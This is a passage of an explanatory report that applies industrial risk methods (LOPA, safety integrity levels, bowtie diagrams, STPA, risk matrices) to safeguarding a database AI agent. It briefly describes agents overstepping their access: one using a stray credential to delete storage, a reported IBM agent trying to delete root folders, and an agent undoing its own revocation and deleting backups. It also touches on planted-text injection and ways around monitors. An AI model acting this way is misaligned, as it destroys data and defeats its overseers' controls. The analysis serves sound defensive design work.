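Engineers loosely use "effectiveness" to mean specificity and dependability together. The layer must stop this particular event in time, and do so reliably. A monitor that reports a deleted table an hour later would not count as prevention. Auditability means that someone can check the claim, for example from test records or a log of what the gate blocked. Access security would rule out a filter whose rules the agent can edit. Management of change would require a new assessment when the provider replaces the model behind the judge, even if the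 company has changed nothing.

Two kinds of layer have a limit on their credit. The first is the plant's ordinary control system, which can be credited with reducing risk by a factor of ten at most, and gets no credit if it caused the trigger. Lundteigen explains that nobody can claim an ordinary controller is more reliable than the minimum for a safety function. For an AI agent, the closest equivalent is its own training and instructions. These may well make mistakes rarer, but that effect belongs in the triggering frequency, so they cannot also count as a layer against a deletion that begins with the agent's own mistake.

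The second is an operator who responds to an alarm. Analysts commonly credit this response with a factor of ten, provided that the operator has enough time to react. Even that credit is controversial. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* notes that many practitioners struggle to decide how much credit to give because an operator, unlike an automatic relief valve, has to act manually and may get it wrong. Primatech would also give no credit to an operator whose own error started the event.

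A supervisor can even make things worse. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report that India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), gives the example of an autonomous car that slows down for black ice. The driver doesn't know about the ice, can't see why the car is going so slowly, and takes over.

By these rules, the engineer who approves risky statements would earn one point at most. Even one point may be too many, because alarms in a well-run plant are rare and require attention, while an approval request may be the thirtieth of the day. An engineer who wrote the ambiguous instruction that led to the mistake would earn no points.

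### When layers share parts

If the layers are not independent, Jahanian recommends replacing LOPA with a fault tree. The analyst puts the accident at the top and works down through its causes, marking which ones can cause it on their own and which must occur together. A sensor that serves two layers appears as the same cause under both, so the calculation treats its failure as a single event.

This can raise the required SIL by one level. In the tank example, suppose instead that both layers are electronic and rely on one pressure sensor, which causes half of each layer's failures. Each layer still has a PFD of 0.1, but a sensor failure disables both layers 5% of the time, and separate failures coincide in another 0.26% of cases. Together the layers fail about 5.3% of the time instead of 1%. This increases the remaining gap from a factor of 200 to about 1,050, so the new function needs SIL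 3. It would also need its own sensor. Engineers often represent such shared causes with a single fraction, the beta factor.

An event tree runs in the other direction, starting from the hazardous event, such as a fire, and branching at each protection according to whether it works. Jahanian says that event trees, like LOPA, depend on independent layers, but Lundteigen shows that the probability on a branch can depend on what happened earlier. In her example, firefighters have a 90% chance of putting out the fire if the detection system worked and a 50% chance if it failed. Both have a point, because a tree can represent dependence if the analyst knows the probabilities for each branch, but with many shared parts it soon becomes too large to draw or check.

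Jahanian's own method lists every combination of working and failed subsystems. He applies it to fires in a 6 km road tunnel, with figures altered to protect the project's confidentiality. Five functions respond to a fire, including automatic smoke extraction, manual smoke extraction and evacuation. They rely on ten subsystems, which gives 1,024 combinations. For each combination, he determines which functions still work and how bad the outcome is. He then adds up the frequencies.

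The worst outcome, in which people may suffocate, occurs when both kinds of smoke extraction and the evacuation fail. All three depend on the plant control system. With a PFD of 0.1 for automatic smoke extraction, Jahanian calculates 0.024 such fires a year, while the tolerable rate is 0.001. Multiplying the three failure probabilities as if they were independent would give only about 0.003. To meet every target, automatic smoke extraction needs a PFD of 0.004, which is SIL 2. Simple multiplication would have made a PFD of 0.04 seem enough to prevent the worst outcome. That is only SIL 1, a full point of credit less than is needed.

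The method still assumes that the ten subsystems are independent, so the problem of dependence remains at the subsystem level. This works in a tunnel because an engineer can find the shared control system on a wiring diagram, but no diagram of an agent deployment would show a weakness that an LLM judge shares with the agent it checks.

### Why software earns its level differently

The failure rates so far describe random hardware failures, in which a part wears out or breaks at an unpredictable moment. A systematic failure has a fixed cause, such as a design fault, a wrong specification or a bad procedure. It recurs whenever the same conditions arise, until someone corrects the cause.

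For example, the database company's rule filter may block commands that empty a table but let through a row deletion whose condition matches every row. It will let that statement through every time. A second copy of the filter on another server will do the same, and a successful test on other statements won't change this.

Software doesn't wear out, so all its own failures are systematic. Its failure rate depends on how often it receives inputs that make it fail, and that frequency can change suddenly when its environment changes. Lundteigen recalls that in the 1980s many engineers doubted whether programmable controllers belonged in safety systems, partly because a fault could stay hidden until particular conditions triggered it.

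Without that rate, IEC 61508 bases its assessment of software on how people develop it. For each level, it lists techniques and how strongly it recommends them. At all four levels, it highly recommends a strongly typed programming language, which lets the compiler catch many errors. It highly recommends systematic checks of error-prone code only at SIL 3 and 4. Some measures apply at every level but become more demanding. For example, project management may be of low effectiveness at SIL 1 and 2 but must be of medium effectiveness at SIL 3 and high at SIL 4. The controller maker ABB even forbids loops in one of its programming languages when engineers use it for safety functions.

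A company that follows the list of techniques for SIL 3 may combine its software with hardware that has a PFD below 0.001, although nobody has measured how often the software fails. The link between technique and failure rate rests on engineering judgement, much like the link between a drone operation's SAIL and its crew training. The list is still useful because an independent assessor can check whether a team followed it, whereas nobody could run a test long enough to confirm the failure rate for SIL 4.

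Equipment can also earn credit through experience in the field. The certification company Exida suggests 30 million operating hours across at least ten different applications, which would take 1,000 devices about 3.4 years. Lundteigen warns that an upgrade can invalidate the record. A popular LLM judge with 100,000 copies running at once would accumulate those hours in less than two weeks, but its failures would be harder to count. A technician can see that a valve hasn't closed, but a dangerous action that a judge wrongly approves may look like any other approved action until someone notices that data is missing.

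### How carmakers split a requirement

Carmakers share out this development effort using a formal standard, ISO 26262, which sets automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) from A to D, with D the most demanding. QM, for "quality management", ranks below A and requires only normal development practice. The level depends on how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where they could happen, and how easily the driver could avoid them.

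Developing everything to ASIL D is expensive, so ISO 26262 allows ASIL decomposition, in which a team splits one safety requirement between two elements with lower ASILs.

| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | C and A, B and B, or D and QM |
| C | B and A, or C and QM |
| B | A and A, or B and QM |
| A | A and QM |

If QM is worth 0 and ASILs A to D are worth 1 to 4, each pair adds up to the original level. For example, an ASIL D requirement that the car must not brake without cause could go to two ASIL B elements, such as a controller that calculates the braking force and a monitor that cuts off the force when it makes no sense. Each element must be able to meet the requirement on its own.

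The team may use the lower levels only if it shows, through a dependent-failure analysis, that the two elements are sufficiently independent. The analysis covers common causes, such as a shared power supply or the same misunderstood specification, and cascades, in which a fault in one element makes the other fail. Two identical copies generally do not qualify, because they contain the same design faults. Decomposition reduces the development rigour required for each element, but the targets for random hardware failure stay at the original level.

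ISO 26262 requires developers to show that redundant safeguards are independent, which is a sensible rule for AI agents too. A rule filter and an LLM judge are plausibly independent because they work in different ways, but the company would still have to look for statements that get past both, such as a deletion hidden inside a stored procedure with a harmless name. The case for independence would be much weaker for two judges from the same provider.

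### Can a learned model hold a level?

Lundteigen says that the current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, does not permit AI in safety functions. Her reasons follow from the standard's reliance on development rigour. A learned model has no explicit specification, only the one implied by its training data, and it may behave unexpectedly if those data were incomplete. Reviewers also cannot read through it as they would read code. A team could therefore follow every technique the standard lists and still not know how the model would behave.

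TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes rather than ruling it all out. In Class I, developers can build and review the technology under existing safety standards. In Class II, those standards are not enough on their own, but additional methods can fill the gaps. In Class III, no known methods are sufficient. A simple linear model whose parameters an engineer set by hand can be in Class I, as can the software libraries that run a neural network. The deep learning model is more likely to be in Class II or III.

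The report also grades how the AI is used. An LLM judge that allows or blocks actions by itself would be at level A1, the most demanding, because it makes automatic decisions inside a safety function. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it, for example by changing how often the function has to act. At level D, isolation prevents the AI from affecting the safety function. For levels A1 to C, the report covers only models that no longer learn once in use, and it identifies no sufficient methods for Class III.

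A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in development. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 sets requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and for AI that helps develop safety functions. Part 3, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when the comment period for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* ended in April 2026.

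IEC 61508 is also being revised. Voting on the main part of the third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association, in *What is IEC 61508?*, expects publication in early 2027. According to the draft scope from BSI, the British standards body, the new edition will apply to Class I software, and to Class II only together with TS 22440. It offers no such route for Class III, so an LLM judge could not earn a SIL, although the hardware that runs a Class III model can have one.

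Developers could measure a judge directly, but the result holds only if future dangerous statements resemble those in the test. If the judge caught every one of about 300 dangerous statements, that would show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 100, which is the limit for SIL 2 on the PFD scale. A company could run that test in an afternoon, and TR 5469 is open to statistical arguments of this kind, though it describes them as relatively novel. An attacker, however, will look for dangerous statements unlike those in the test, and so far the standards offer little help with attackers. The draft third edition requires analysts to consider malicious actions when they identify hazards, but it leaves the defences to separate security standards.

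A conventional safety function around an AI agent is easier to credit. The agent is then the thing under control, as the plant would be, and the protection can be ordinary software that engineers specify, review and test. Narrow permissions and a simple rule filter could in principle earn a safety integrity level, provided the agent cannot bypass them. The company could still run the LLM judge in front of the filter, where it might stop many dangerous statements, but it would have to set the filter's requirement as if the judge were not there.

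## What does a bowtie diagram add, and when does a barrier count?

A bowtie diagram shows on one page how an accident could happen and what should stop it. The knot in the middle is the top event, the moment when people lose control of something dangerous. Possible causes are on the left and possible outcomes on the right. LOPA uses much of the same information, but it takes one cause and one outcome at a time and reduces each protection to a failure probability. A bowtie puts all the paths side by side and can record why each protection might fail.

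### The parts of a bowtie

The main guidance is *Bow Ties in Risk Management*, published in 2018 by CCPS and the Energy Institute, a professional body for the energy industry. It describes eight parts of a bowtie diagram, illustrated here with a petrol tank.

| Part | Meaning | Example at a fuel depot |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | An activity or material that could do harm | Storing petrol in a large tank |
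| Top event | The loss of control over the hazard | The tank overflows |
| Threat | Something that would cause the top event if no barrier stopped it | A delivery continues after the tank is full |
| Consequence | A harmful result of the top event | Petrol reaches the groundwater |
| Preventive barrier | A measure between a threat and the top event | An automatic shut-off |
| Recovery barrier | A measure between the top event and a consequence | A wall around the tank that holds spilled petrol |
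| Degradation factor | Something that weakens a barrier | Technicians leave the shut-off switch in the wrong setting |
| Degradation control | A measure against a degradation factor | A test of the switch after maintenance |

The guidance itself says "mitigation barrier" for a recovery barrier.

The faulty switch is a real case from the Buncefield fuel depot in England, where a tank overflowed in December 2005 and the petrol vapour exploded. *Standardisation of Bow Tie Methodology and Terminology via a CCPS/EI Book* (Manton, Johnson and colleagues, 2017) explains that workers had taken the switch out of service a few months earlier and put it back set to respond to a low fuel level instead of a very high one. A list of the depot's protections would still have included an automatic shut-off. Manton and colleagues see the study of how barriers weaken as the most important difference between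 bowties and methods such as LOPA.

The earliest known mention of the bowtie method is in lecture notes from a course that the chemical company ICI gave at the University of Queensland. The method spread after the official inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform disaster criticised the industry's understanding of its own hazards. Shell then built bowties into its safety management and developed software for drawing them.

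Bengio and colleagues use a simpler picture, the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model, to show how AI developers can combine imperfect safeguards. Each layer of defence is a slice of cheese, and its weaknesses are holes that keep changing in size and position. An accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. The model shows why several layers are better than one, but it uses a single stack of slices for all dangers. A bowtie gives each threat its own line of barriers, so a reader can see which threats each barrier guards against.

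### The database agent's bowtie

The hazard is an AI agent with write access to the production database. The top event is the production database or its storage starting to carry out a destructive command. A leak of customer records would need a separate bowtie because it is a different top event and backups don't mitigate it.

Each threat must be specific, and it must be enough to cause the top event if there are no barriers. "The model makes a mistake" is too vague to show which barrier should respond. These three are more useful:

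- The agent misreads an instruction. An engineer asks it to remove the test orders, and it also deletes the live orders of a customer called Test Equipment Ltd.
- Someone plants text in a document that the agent reads, telling it to empty a table.
- The agent is too eager to finish a task. When a repair keeps failing, it uses a stray credential to delete the storage volume.

The third threat resembles the PocketOS deletion. In *The Perils of Agency*, an IBM developer also described an IT agent that the company's security team flagged for "trying to find and delete root folder".

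The preventive barriers are the company's four existing mitigations: narrow permissions, the rule filter, the LLM judge and the engineer's approval. All four apply to the misread instruction. If the judge reads the same document as the agent, planted text could mislead both. None of the four applies to the stray credential if it lets the agent bypass them.

On the right, the consequences are a permanent loss of records, an outage, and further damage if the agent carries on. Backups the agent can't reach protect against permanent loss. A rate limit caps how many rows the agent can delete in an hour, and credential revocation cuts off the agent's access once something looks wrong. If the agent deletes rows a few at a time, the rate limit and revocation could save most of the table. If a single command deletes the whole storage volume, they come too late, and only the backups or a delay on deletions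 can save the data.

Each barrier has its own degradation factors. The backups may be unusable without anyone knowing, because nobody has tried to restore one, so the company could run a restore test every month. The provider may change the model behind the judge, and the engineer may approve requests without reading them. Slides by Cowley, Scanlon and colleagues (2018), also titled *Bow Ties in Risk Management*, treat human error of this kind as a degradation factor rather than a threat, and recommend asking which barrier the error would defeat. A careless approval fits this description because it deletes something only if the agent has already proposed a destructive action.

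### Which entries count as barriers?

Under the 2018 guidance, a barrier must be effective, independent and auditable. A preventive barrier is effective if it can stop the threat completely on its own, while a recovery barrier can be effective even if it only reduces the harm. Effectiveness depends on what the barrier does when it works, so an LLM judge that misses 1 in 10 dangerous statements can still qualify as effective. A barrier must be independent of both the threat and the other barriers on the same path. Independence and auditability mean much the same as in LOPA.

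An active barrier, one that responds to an event, must also be able to detect, decide and act. A shut-off valve without its sensor and controller is therefore only part of a barrier, and so is credential revocation if nothing monitors for unusual deletions.

Without such rules, diagrams fill up with weak entries. In a conference paper with the same title as the book, Johnson, Manton and colleagues (2018) show a drilling contractor's bowtie with 20 preventive and 32 recovery barriers. They expect one to five barriers on each threat line under the rules, and they warn that a long list can convince managers that an accident is impossible. Most of the surplus entries are useful, but they support a barrier instead of being one. Four entries likely to appear in the database agent's bowtie have this problem or a worse one.

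| Entry | Why it is not a barrier | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| A policy document that bans deletions | It cannot detect or stop a command | Degradation control for the filter and the approval |
| A training course for engineers | It may improve the approval but stops nothing by itself | Degradation control for the approval |
| A system prompt that tells the agent not to delete data | It works only through the agent, whose behaviour is the threat | The estimate of how often the threat occurs |
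| A log nobody reads | Nobody decides or acts on what it records | Nowhere, until it sets off an alarm and a response |

The system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its agent, is probably the most tempting of these. Developers in *The Perils of Agency* typically wrote their agents' rules as prompts, and one conceded that the constraints "are not really constraints". *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) compares a language model's security gap to the hole in a doughnut. Better prompts and further training can shrink the gap, but the company still has only one layer of defence.

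Published bowties for AI are mostly brief illustrations, and several of their barriers would fail these tests. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) sketches one in which humans lose control of a powerful agent. Two of its three preventive barriers are red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and interpretability tools (which help researchers understand a model's inner workings). Both can reveal a problem, but someone still has to act on it. The third, a limit on computing power, could stop some threats directly if the agent could not lift it.

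*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) uses the example of an AI giving someone information about making bioweapons, and lists censoring the model's output as a recovery barrier. But a filter that blocks the answer before the user sees it would prevent the top event, so it belongs on the left of the diagram, with the preventive barriers.

In *The Perils of Agency*, each developer drew a bowtie diagram for a risk their team had tried to reduce. The study found that they lacked reliable ways to assess whether their controls worked. Without a reliable assessment, even a well-designed control would fail the auditability test.

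### One part behind two barriers

A bowtie shows each barrier as a box but doesn't show the parts that barriers share. *ReSonAte* (2021), a method for assessing autonomous systems while they run, has a formal rule that lines may branch or join only at the top event. Suppose the LLM judge and the monitor that triggers credential revocation run on the same model. They appear as separate boxes on opposite sides of the top event, although a deletion that looks like routine cleaning could get past both. CCPS and the Energy Institute define independence over an entire path, so this pair would not count as independent, but a reader can't tell that from the diagram.

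*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, recommends that safeguards rely on partly independent observations, models and authority. These correspond closely to detecting, deciding and acting, so the database company could list what each barrier uses for each step and look for repeats.

| Barrier | Detects from | Decides with | Acts through |
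|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The statement | Database access rules | An account with a key in the credential store |
| Rule filter | The statement | Fixed patterns | The gateway |
| LLM judge | The statement and the task | Model A | The gateway |
| Engineer's approval | The statement and the agent's explanation | The engineer | The gateway |
| Credential revocation | The database log | Model A | The credential store |
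| Backups | The live data | A fixed schedule | An account with a key in the credential store |

In this invented setup, a route around the gateway defeats three barriers. An agent that can read and change the credential store could get a more powerful key, undo its own revocation and delete the backups. Two barriers depend on Model A. If the agent also runs on Model A, the company is using a model to guard itself, which *From Alignment to Access Control* advises against.

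### From boxes to numbers

The 2018 guidance treats bowties as qualitative, but a company can quantify them because the left half resembles a fault tree and the right half an event tree. As in LOPA, the company multiplies each threat's frequency by the miss rates of the barriers on that threat's line, then adds the results for all the lines.

Suppose each barrier misses 1 command in 10.

| Threat | Times a year | Barriers that count | Top events a year |
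|---|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction | 7 | Permissions, filter, judge, engineer | 0.0007 |
| Planted text | 3 | Permissions, filter, engineer | 0.003 |
| Stray credential | 0.1 | None | 0.1 |
| Total | 10.1 | | 0.1037 |

A destructive command reaches production about once in ten years, almost always because of the stray credential. If the company had assumed that all ten commands a year pass through the same four barriers, it would have calculated a rate of once in 1,000 years. Separate lines are therefore useful even when the numbers are rough.

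The company calculates the frequency of permanent loss by multiplying the total by the chance that the backups fail. If that chance is 1 in 100, permanent loss happens about once in 1,000 years. But the stray credential might also open the backups, in which case the 1 in 100 figure is wrong on the line that matters most.

Because of the shared credential, the backups get more credit than they should. The company can also count the same barrier more than once. If it gives the engineer's approval, the training course and the policy document a box and a factor of ten each, it credits one engineer with a factor of 1,000. If it measures how often the agent proposes destructive statements with the system prompt in place, and then enters the prompt as a barrier, it counts the prompt twice. Overlapping threats cause the opposite error, because a planted note that leads the agent to misread an instruction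 could appear on two lines and make the total too high.

Johnson and colleagues advise against complicated scores for barriers. Some companies tried numerical scores but moved away from them, partly because they were time-consuming and people could game them. They recommend using colours to show a barrier's current condition, from green for effective to red for not effective, with white for "no data". A new LLM judge would often have to be marked white.

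*ReSonAte*, by contrast, quantifies a bowtie for a simulated vehicle with a learned controller. It measures how many threats occur per minute in the simulator, and it lets the barriers' success probabilities change with readings from the vehicle's monitors. Varying the probabilities is more realistic than giving a fixed credit, since an LLM judge will also do better on some inputs than on others. The method requires a simulator that can produce enough threats to measure, and the results apply only to conditions like those in the simulator.

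### Accidents in which every part works

The safety researchers Nancy Leveson and Erik Hollnagel have long argued that accidents in complex systems can arise from interactions between parts that all work as designed, rather than following a simple chain from cause to failed barrier to harm. In Leveson's theory, which Chatzimichailidou (2024) summarises in workshop slides, accidents happen when a system does not adequately enforce the constraints that keep it safe.

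System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) applies this theory. Analysts list the losses they want to avoid and the system states that could lead to them. They then draw the system as control loops, in which a controller sends commands and receives feedback, and ask when each command would be unsafe.

Suppose a separate program copies old orders to an archive every night and marks each one "archived" when copying begins. The database agent is told to delete orders with that mark. Usually the copying finishes first, but one night it runs slowly, and the agent deletes orders that are not yet in the archive. The agent followed its instructions and the archive program worked as designed. The permissions allowed the deletion, the filter found no forbidden pattern, and the judge and the engineer approved a routine job. An STPA analyst who asked when this deletion would be unsafe could have found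 that it is unsafe until the copy is complete.

CCPS and the Energy Institute reply that a bowtie doesn't assume any particular mechanism behind an accident, and that a team can base one on Leveson's methods. The company could add "deletion before the copy is complete" as a threat, with a check for a finished copy as its barrier. But someone has to discover the threat first, and they also say in their guidance that bowtie analysis is not a way to identify hazards. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) considers bowties unsuitable for risks that involve complex interactions between events. It makes sense to use STPA first to look for dangerous paths, then a bowtie to show what guards each one.

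Recovery barriers depend less on that search. The previous night's backup would contain the deleted orders whatever caused the deletion, as long as someone noticed they were missing before the company overwrote the backup.

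## What goes wrong when risk scores are added and multiplied?

Many scoring forms require companies to add or multiply ranks. This can put the threats to a company's database in the wrong order, even if the company has identified every threat and scored each one honestly.

### Ranks and quantities

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) uses the psychologist S. S. Stevens's classification of scales by the operations they support. People can compare two values on an ordinal scale, such as school grades or places in a race, but cannot meaningfully add or multiply them. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, differences between values are also meaningful. Calling one value twice another makes sense only on a ratio scale, such as weight or probability.

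A risk matrix is a table with likelihood on one side, severity on the other and a risk class in each cell. In a typical example from Northern Ireland's health service, HSC Business Services Organisation (2026) ranks both from 1 to 5 and multiplies the ranks. A product of 1 to 3 is low risk, 4 to 6 moderate, 8 to 12 high, and 15 to 25 extreme. Suppose the database company adopts these classes but defines the ranks itself, so that each step up in rank is a tenfold increase in likelihood or severity.

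| Rank | Cost of one event | How often it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under $1,000 | Less than once in 100 years |
| 2 | $1,000 to $10,000 | Once in 10 to 100 years |
| 3 | $10,000 to $100,000 | Once in 1 to 10 years |
| 4 | $100,000 to $1 million | 1 to 10 times a year |
| 5 | Over $1 million | More than 10 times a year |

Deleting the whole database would cost $5 million and happens once in 150 years, which averages about $33,000 a year. It scores 5 × 1 = 5, a moderate risk. A corrupted revenue report costs $20,000 and happens once in five years, which averages $4,000 a year. It scores 3 × 3 = 9, a high risk. The company would deal with the report first, although the deletion costs about eight times as much a year on average.

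If the company added the ranks, both events would tie at 6, which is still wrong, but less wrong than multiplying them. Multiplying the ranks doesn't approximate anything useful, but adding them approximates multiplying the real quantities, because each rank here is a rounded logarithm.

### Coarse classes and reversed rankings

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) showed that matrices can mislead even if nobody does arithmetic with the ranks. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, because it puts very different risks in the same class.

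Krisper repeats an example from Cox that uses a US military standard. One fuel leak loses an ounce five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week. Another loses ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the top frequency class, so their ratings differ only by severity, and the leak that loses less fuel overall gets the higher risk rating. An open-ended top class is a particular problem for AI agents. An agent that runs 1,000 statements a day can make a trivial error often enough to do serious damage, and the matrix would give that error the same frequency rating as one that happens once a week.

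Some reversals are unavoidable. Events of equal risk lie on a downward-sloping curve, because a more severe event must be rarer to carry the same risk. The borders between cells are horizontal and vertical, so they cut across these curves. Near any border, some events in the higher-rated cell carry less risk than some in the lower-rated cell.

Eight to Late's blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains what Cox derived from this. He required that every red risk be greater than every green one, that no small increase in both likelihood and severity move a risk straight from green to red, and that equal risks get the same colour as far as a grid allows. On a three-by-three matrix with three colours and evenly spaced classes, only one colouring meets all three conditions. The lowest row and column are green, the top corner is red, and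 the rest is yellow. An event in the highest severity class is therefore green if it falls in the lowest likelihood class.

A risk matrix can even do worse than a coin toss. Suppose severity and likelihood both run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. The matrix rates a risk as high if both are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. Suppose also that more severe events are less likely, with likelihood equal to 0.75 minus severity.

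| Event | Severity | Likelihood | Risk | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| B | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.140 | Low |
| C | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |

Event B carries more than twice the risk of A or C, but the matrix puts it in the lower class. Risk is greatest in the middle of the line, so in this example the matrix wrongly ranks every medium event above every low one, whereas random guessing would get about half of these comparisons right.

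In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) expect this kind of negative correlation to be common, because risk managers have already made many of the worst events rare. They tested Cox's concern on 12 hazards from blood transfusions in Canada, using tenfold steps for both scales. The correlation was strong (−0.81), but the matrix still separated the low risks from the medium ones. Reversals appeared only when the team added invented hazards that followed the same trend. However, the low class covered a thousandfold range of risk. The result is somewhat reassuring, but some of the agreement was built in because the team used the same severity judgements for the matrix and the "true" risks.

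### Changing the scale changes the order

The ranking can also change depending on whether greater risks get higher or lower numbers. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014) summarises a review by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel of 30 oil and gas papers that promoted risk matrices. A higher score meant greater risk in 25 of the papers and lower risk in the other five.

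If the database company reverses its ranks, so that 1 is the worst, the deletion scores 1 × 5 = 5 and the corrupted report still scores 9. A lower score is now more urgent, so the deletion comes first, even though nothing about the agent has changed. If the company adds the ranks instead, the two events tie whichever way the ranks run.

Thomas and his co-authors also varied the widths of the classes and found that a small change could reorder the risks. One matrix they describe puts every loss above $20 million in its top class, so a loss just over that amount counts the same as a loss of $50 billion. They found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions.

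In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways a product or process can fail and rank each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection, where 10 is the worst. They multiply the three ranks to get a risk priority number. The detection rank works like a mitigation credit, since it falls when a check is more likely to catch the failure. A failure that could injure someone (severity 10), with an occurrence of 6 and a good check (detection 2), scores 120, the same as an equally frequent slight inconvenience (severity 2) that nobody would detect (detection 10).

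*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes further faults that the engineer John Bowles identified. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as scores, and the highest score below 1,000 is 900. Raising severity by one point can also add very different amounts to two failures that both score 192. If occurrence and detection are both 8, raising severity from 3 to 4 adds 64 points. If occurrence is 3 and detection is 8, raising severity from 8 to 9 adds only 24.

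The steps between ranks are uneven. *dP-FMEA* (Maisano, Franceschini and Antonelli, 2020) reproduces a car industry table in which an occurrence rank of 10 means a probability of about 10%, and a rank of 5 means about 0.05%. Cutting the probability 200-fold therefore only halves the risk priority number. Going from 10 to 9 halves the probability, but going from 4 to 3 cuts it tenfold, so a one-step credit doesn't correspond to a fixed reduction in probability. In 2019 the American and German car industries' joint handbook replaced the risk priority number with an "action priority", which gives severity the most weight and detection the least.

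Shebl and colleagues also compared two hospital teams' scores with incident reports on the two antibiotics the teams had assessed. The teams had missed the type of failure behind 9 of 22 incidents, including seven omitted doses. They expected most failures to happen at least monthly, while staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. Hospitals don't record every incident, so the teams' frequencies may have been more accurate than this comparison suggests, but under-reporting cannot explain why the teams overlooked omitted doses.

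### What happens at a class boundary

The same mitigation credit can lower the risk class or leave it unchanged, depending on the starting score. In the Northern Irish matrix, lowering the likelihood of a catastrophic event from 3 to 2 reduces the score from 15 to 10 and the class from extreme to high. The same reduction for a minor event lowers the score from 6 to 4, but the class stays moderate.

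Small differences in evidence can also shift a risk rating by a whole class. Carmakers' exposure ranks under ISO 26262 distinguish situations that most drivers meet "a few times a year" from those an average driver meets once a month or more. Krisper asks whether the dividing line is six times a year. For the most severe and least controllable hazards, the answer determines whether the rating is ASIL B or ASIL C. He estimates that moving from ASIL D, the top class, to C halves the development effort. Drone risk scores can shift in the same way. On EASA's delivery route, an 18% reduction in population density earned a full point.

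Rounding errors can add up when a company stacks credits. A mitigation that misses 3 dangerous statements in 10 is worth 0.52 points, which rounds to 1. Four of them would earn four points, implying a 10,000-fold reduction. Even if they failed independently, they would let through 81 dangerous statements in 10,000, about a 123-fold reduction, or 2.1 points. Adding the unrounded values and rounding down once at the end would avoid this error.

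Averages can hide a single severe problem. An agent that scores 5 for its power to delete data and 1 on four other dimensions averages 1.8, which makes it look safer than an agent that scores 2 on all five. Multiplying likelihood by consequence and taking the highest product doesn't always help. *Risk matrix*, from New Zealand's transport agency (NZTA), gives the example of a derailment with a possible chance of moderate property damage (3 × 3 = 9) and a rare chance of a death (1 × 5 = 5). The derailment scores 9, and the risk of death has no effect on the score. The agency lets assessors use the rating for the worst consequence instead.

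### Honest raters who disagree

The best evidence on disagreement between raters comes from computer security. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) grades the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the rater answers eight questions, such as whether an attack needs a user to do something, and a formula turns the answers into a score. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high", and scores of 9.0 or above are "critical".

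Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users, with an average of 6.5 years' experience with the system, to rate four flaws each from a set of eight. One flaw let an attacker store malicious code on a web page that would run whenever someone visited. 58% said this attack needs a user's involvement, as the official examples do. The agreement coefficient was 0.02, where 1 would be full agreement. Raters also split about 60 to 40 on whether a flaw affects anything beyond the vulnerable component's own security scope. One wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses". CVSS 4.0 has since dropped the scope question.

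Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them put at least one in a different severity class. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 changed class. Everyday scoring is probably more consistent than this, because the researchers chose flaws and questions that experts found contentious. But the flaws were common types, and years of experience made no measurable difference. People who consulted the documentation while scoring did better, although about 30% of the users had never read it. One participant chose an answer because it gave the low score they thought was right, which suggests that some raters decide on the score first.

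An earlier survey by Holm and Afridi, cited by Wunder and colleagues, used mostly randomly chosen flaws and an older version of CVSS. It found that 38% of ratings differed in severity from those in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Organisations also disagree with each other. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) compares NVD's scores with those of the bodies that register new flaws. Software vendors often gave higher scores than NVD and researchers often gave lower ones, so vendors did not generally play down their own flaws. The gap has narrowed since 2025, possibly because descriptions have become more detailed.

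Reviewers of an AI agent would have to answer similar questions, such as whether a planted instruction "requires" an engineer's involvement if the engineer only opened the file. Two careful reviewers could disagree by one rank, which could be enough to move the agent into another class.

### Which objections reach the drone method?

Most of the defenders claim only modest benefits for matrices. Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, values them for keeping workshops on track, provoking discussion and directing attention to the biggest risks. Vatanpour and colleagues would also keep them, as long as the result only informs the decision. Even among Wunder's participants, 80% found CVSS useful. These uses are reasonable, for instance when a company is deciding which of its agents to examine first.

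Krisper wants to replace ranks with ranges and probability distributions, to preserve the uncertainty that a class hides. But few people have the data for such distributions when it comes to AI agents. A practical improvement is to define each class in units, so that everyone at least knows what a rank means. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* includes examples such as a likelihood between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per year on one site. Primatech adds that designers can avoid reversals by carefully mapping the ranks to an explicit model of risk, though Cox's geometry implies that some reversals will remain near the borders.

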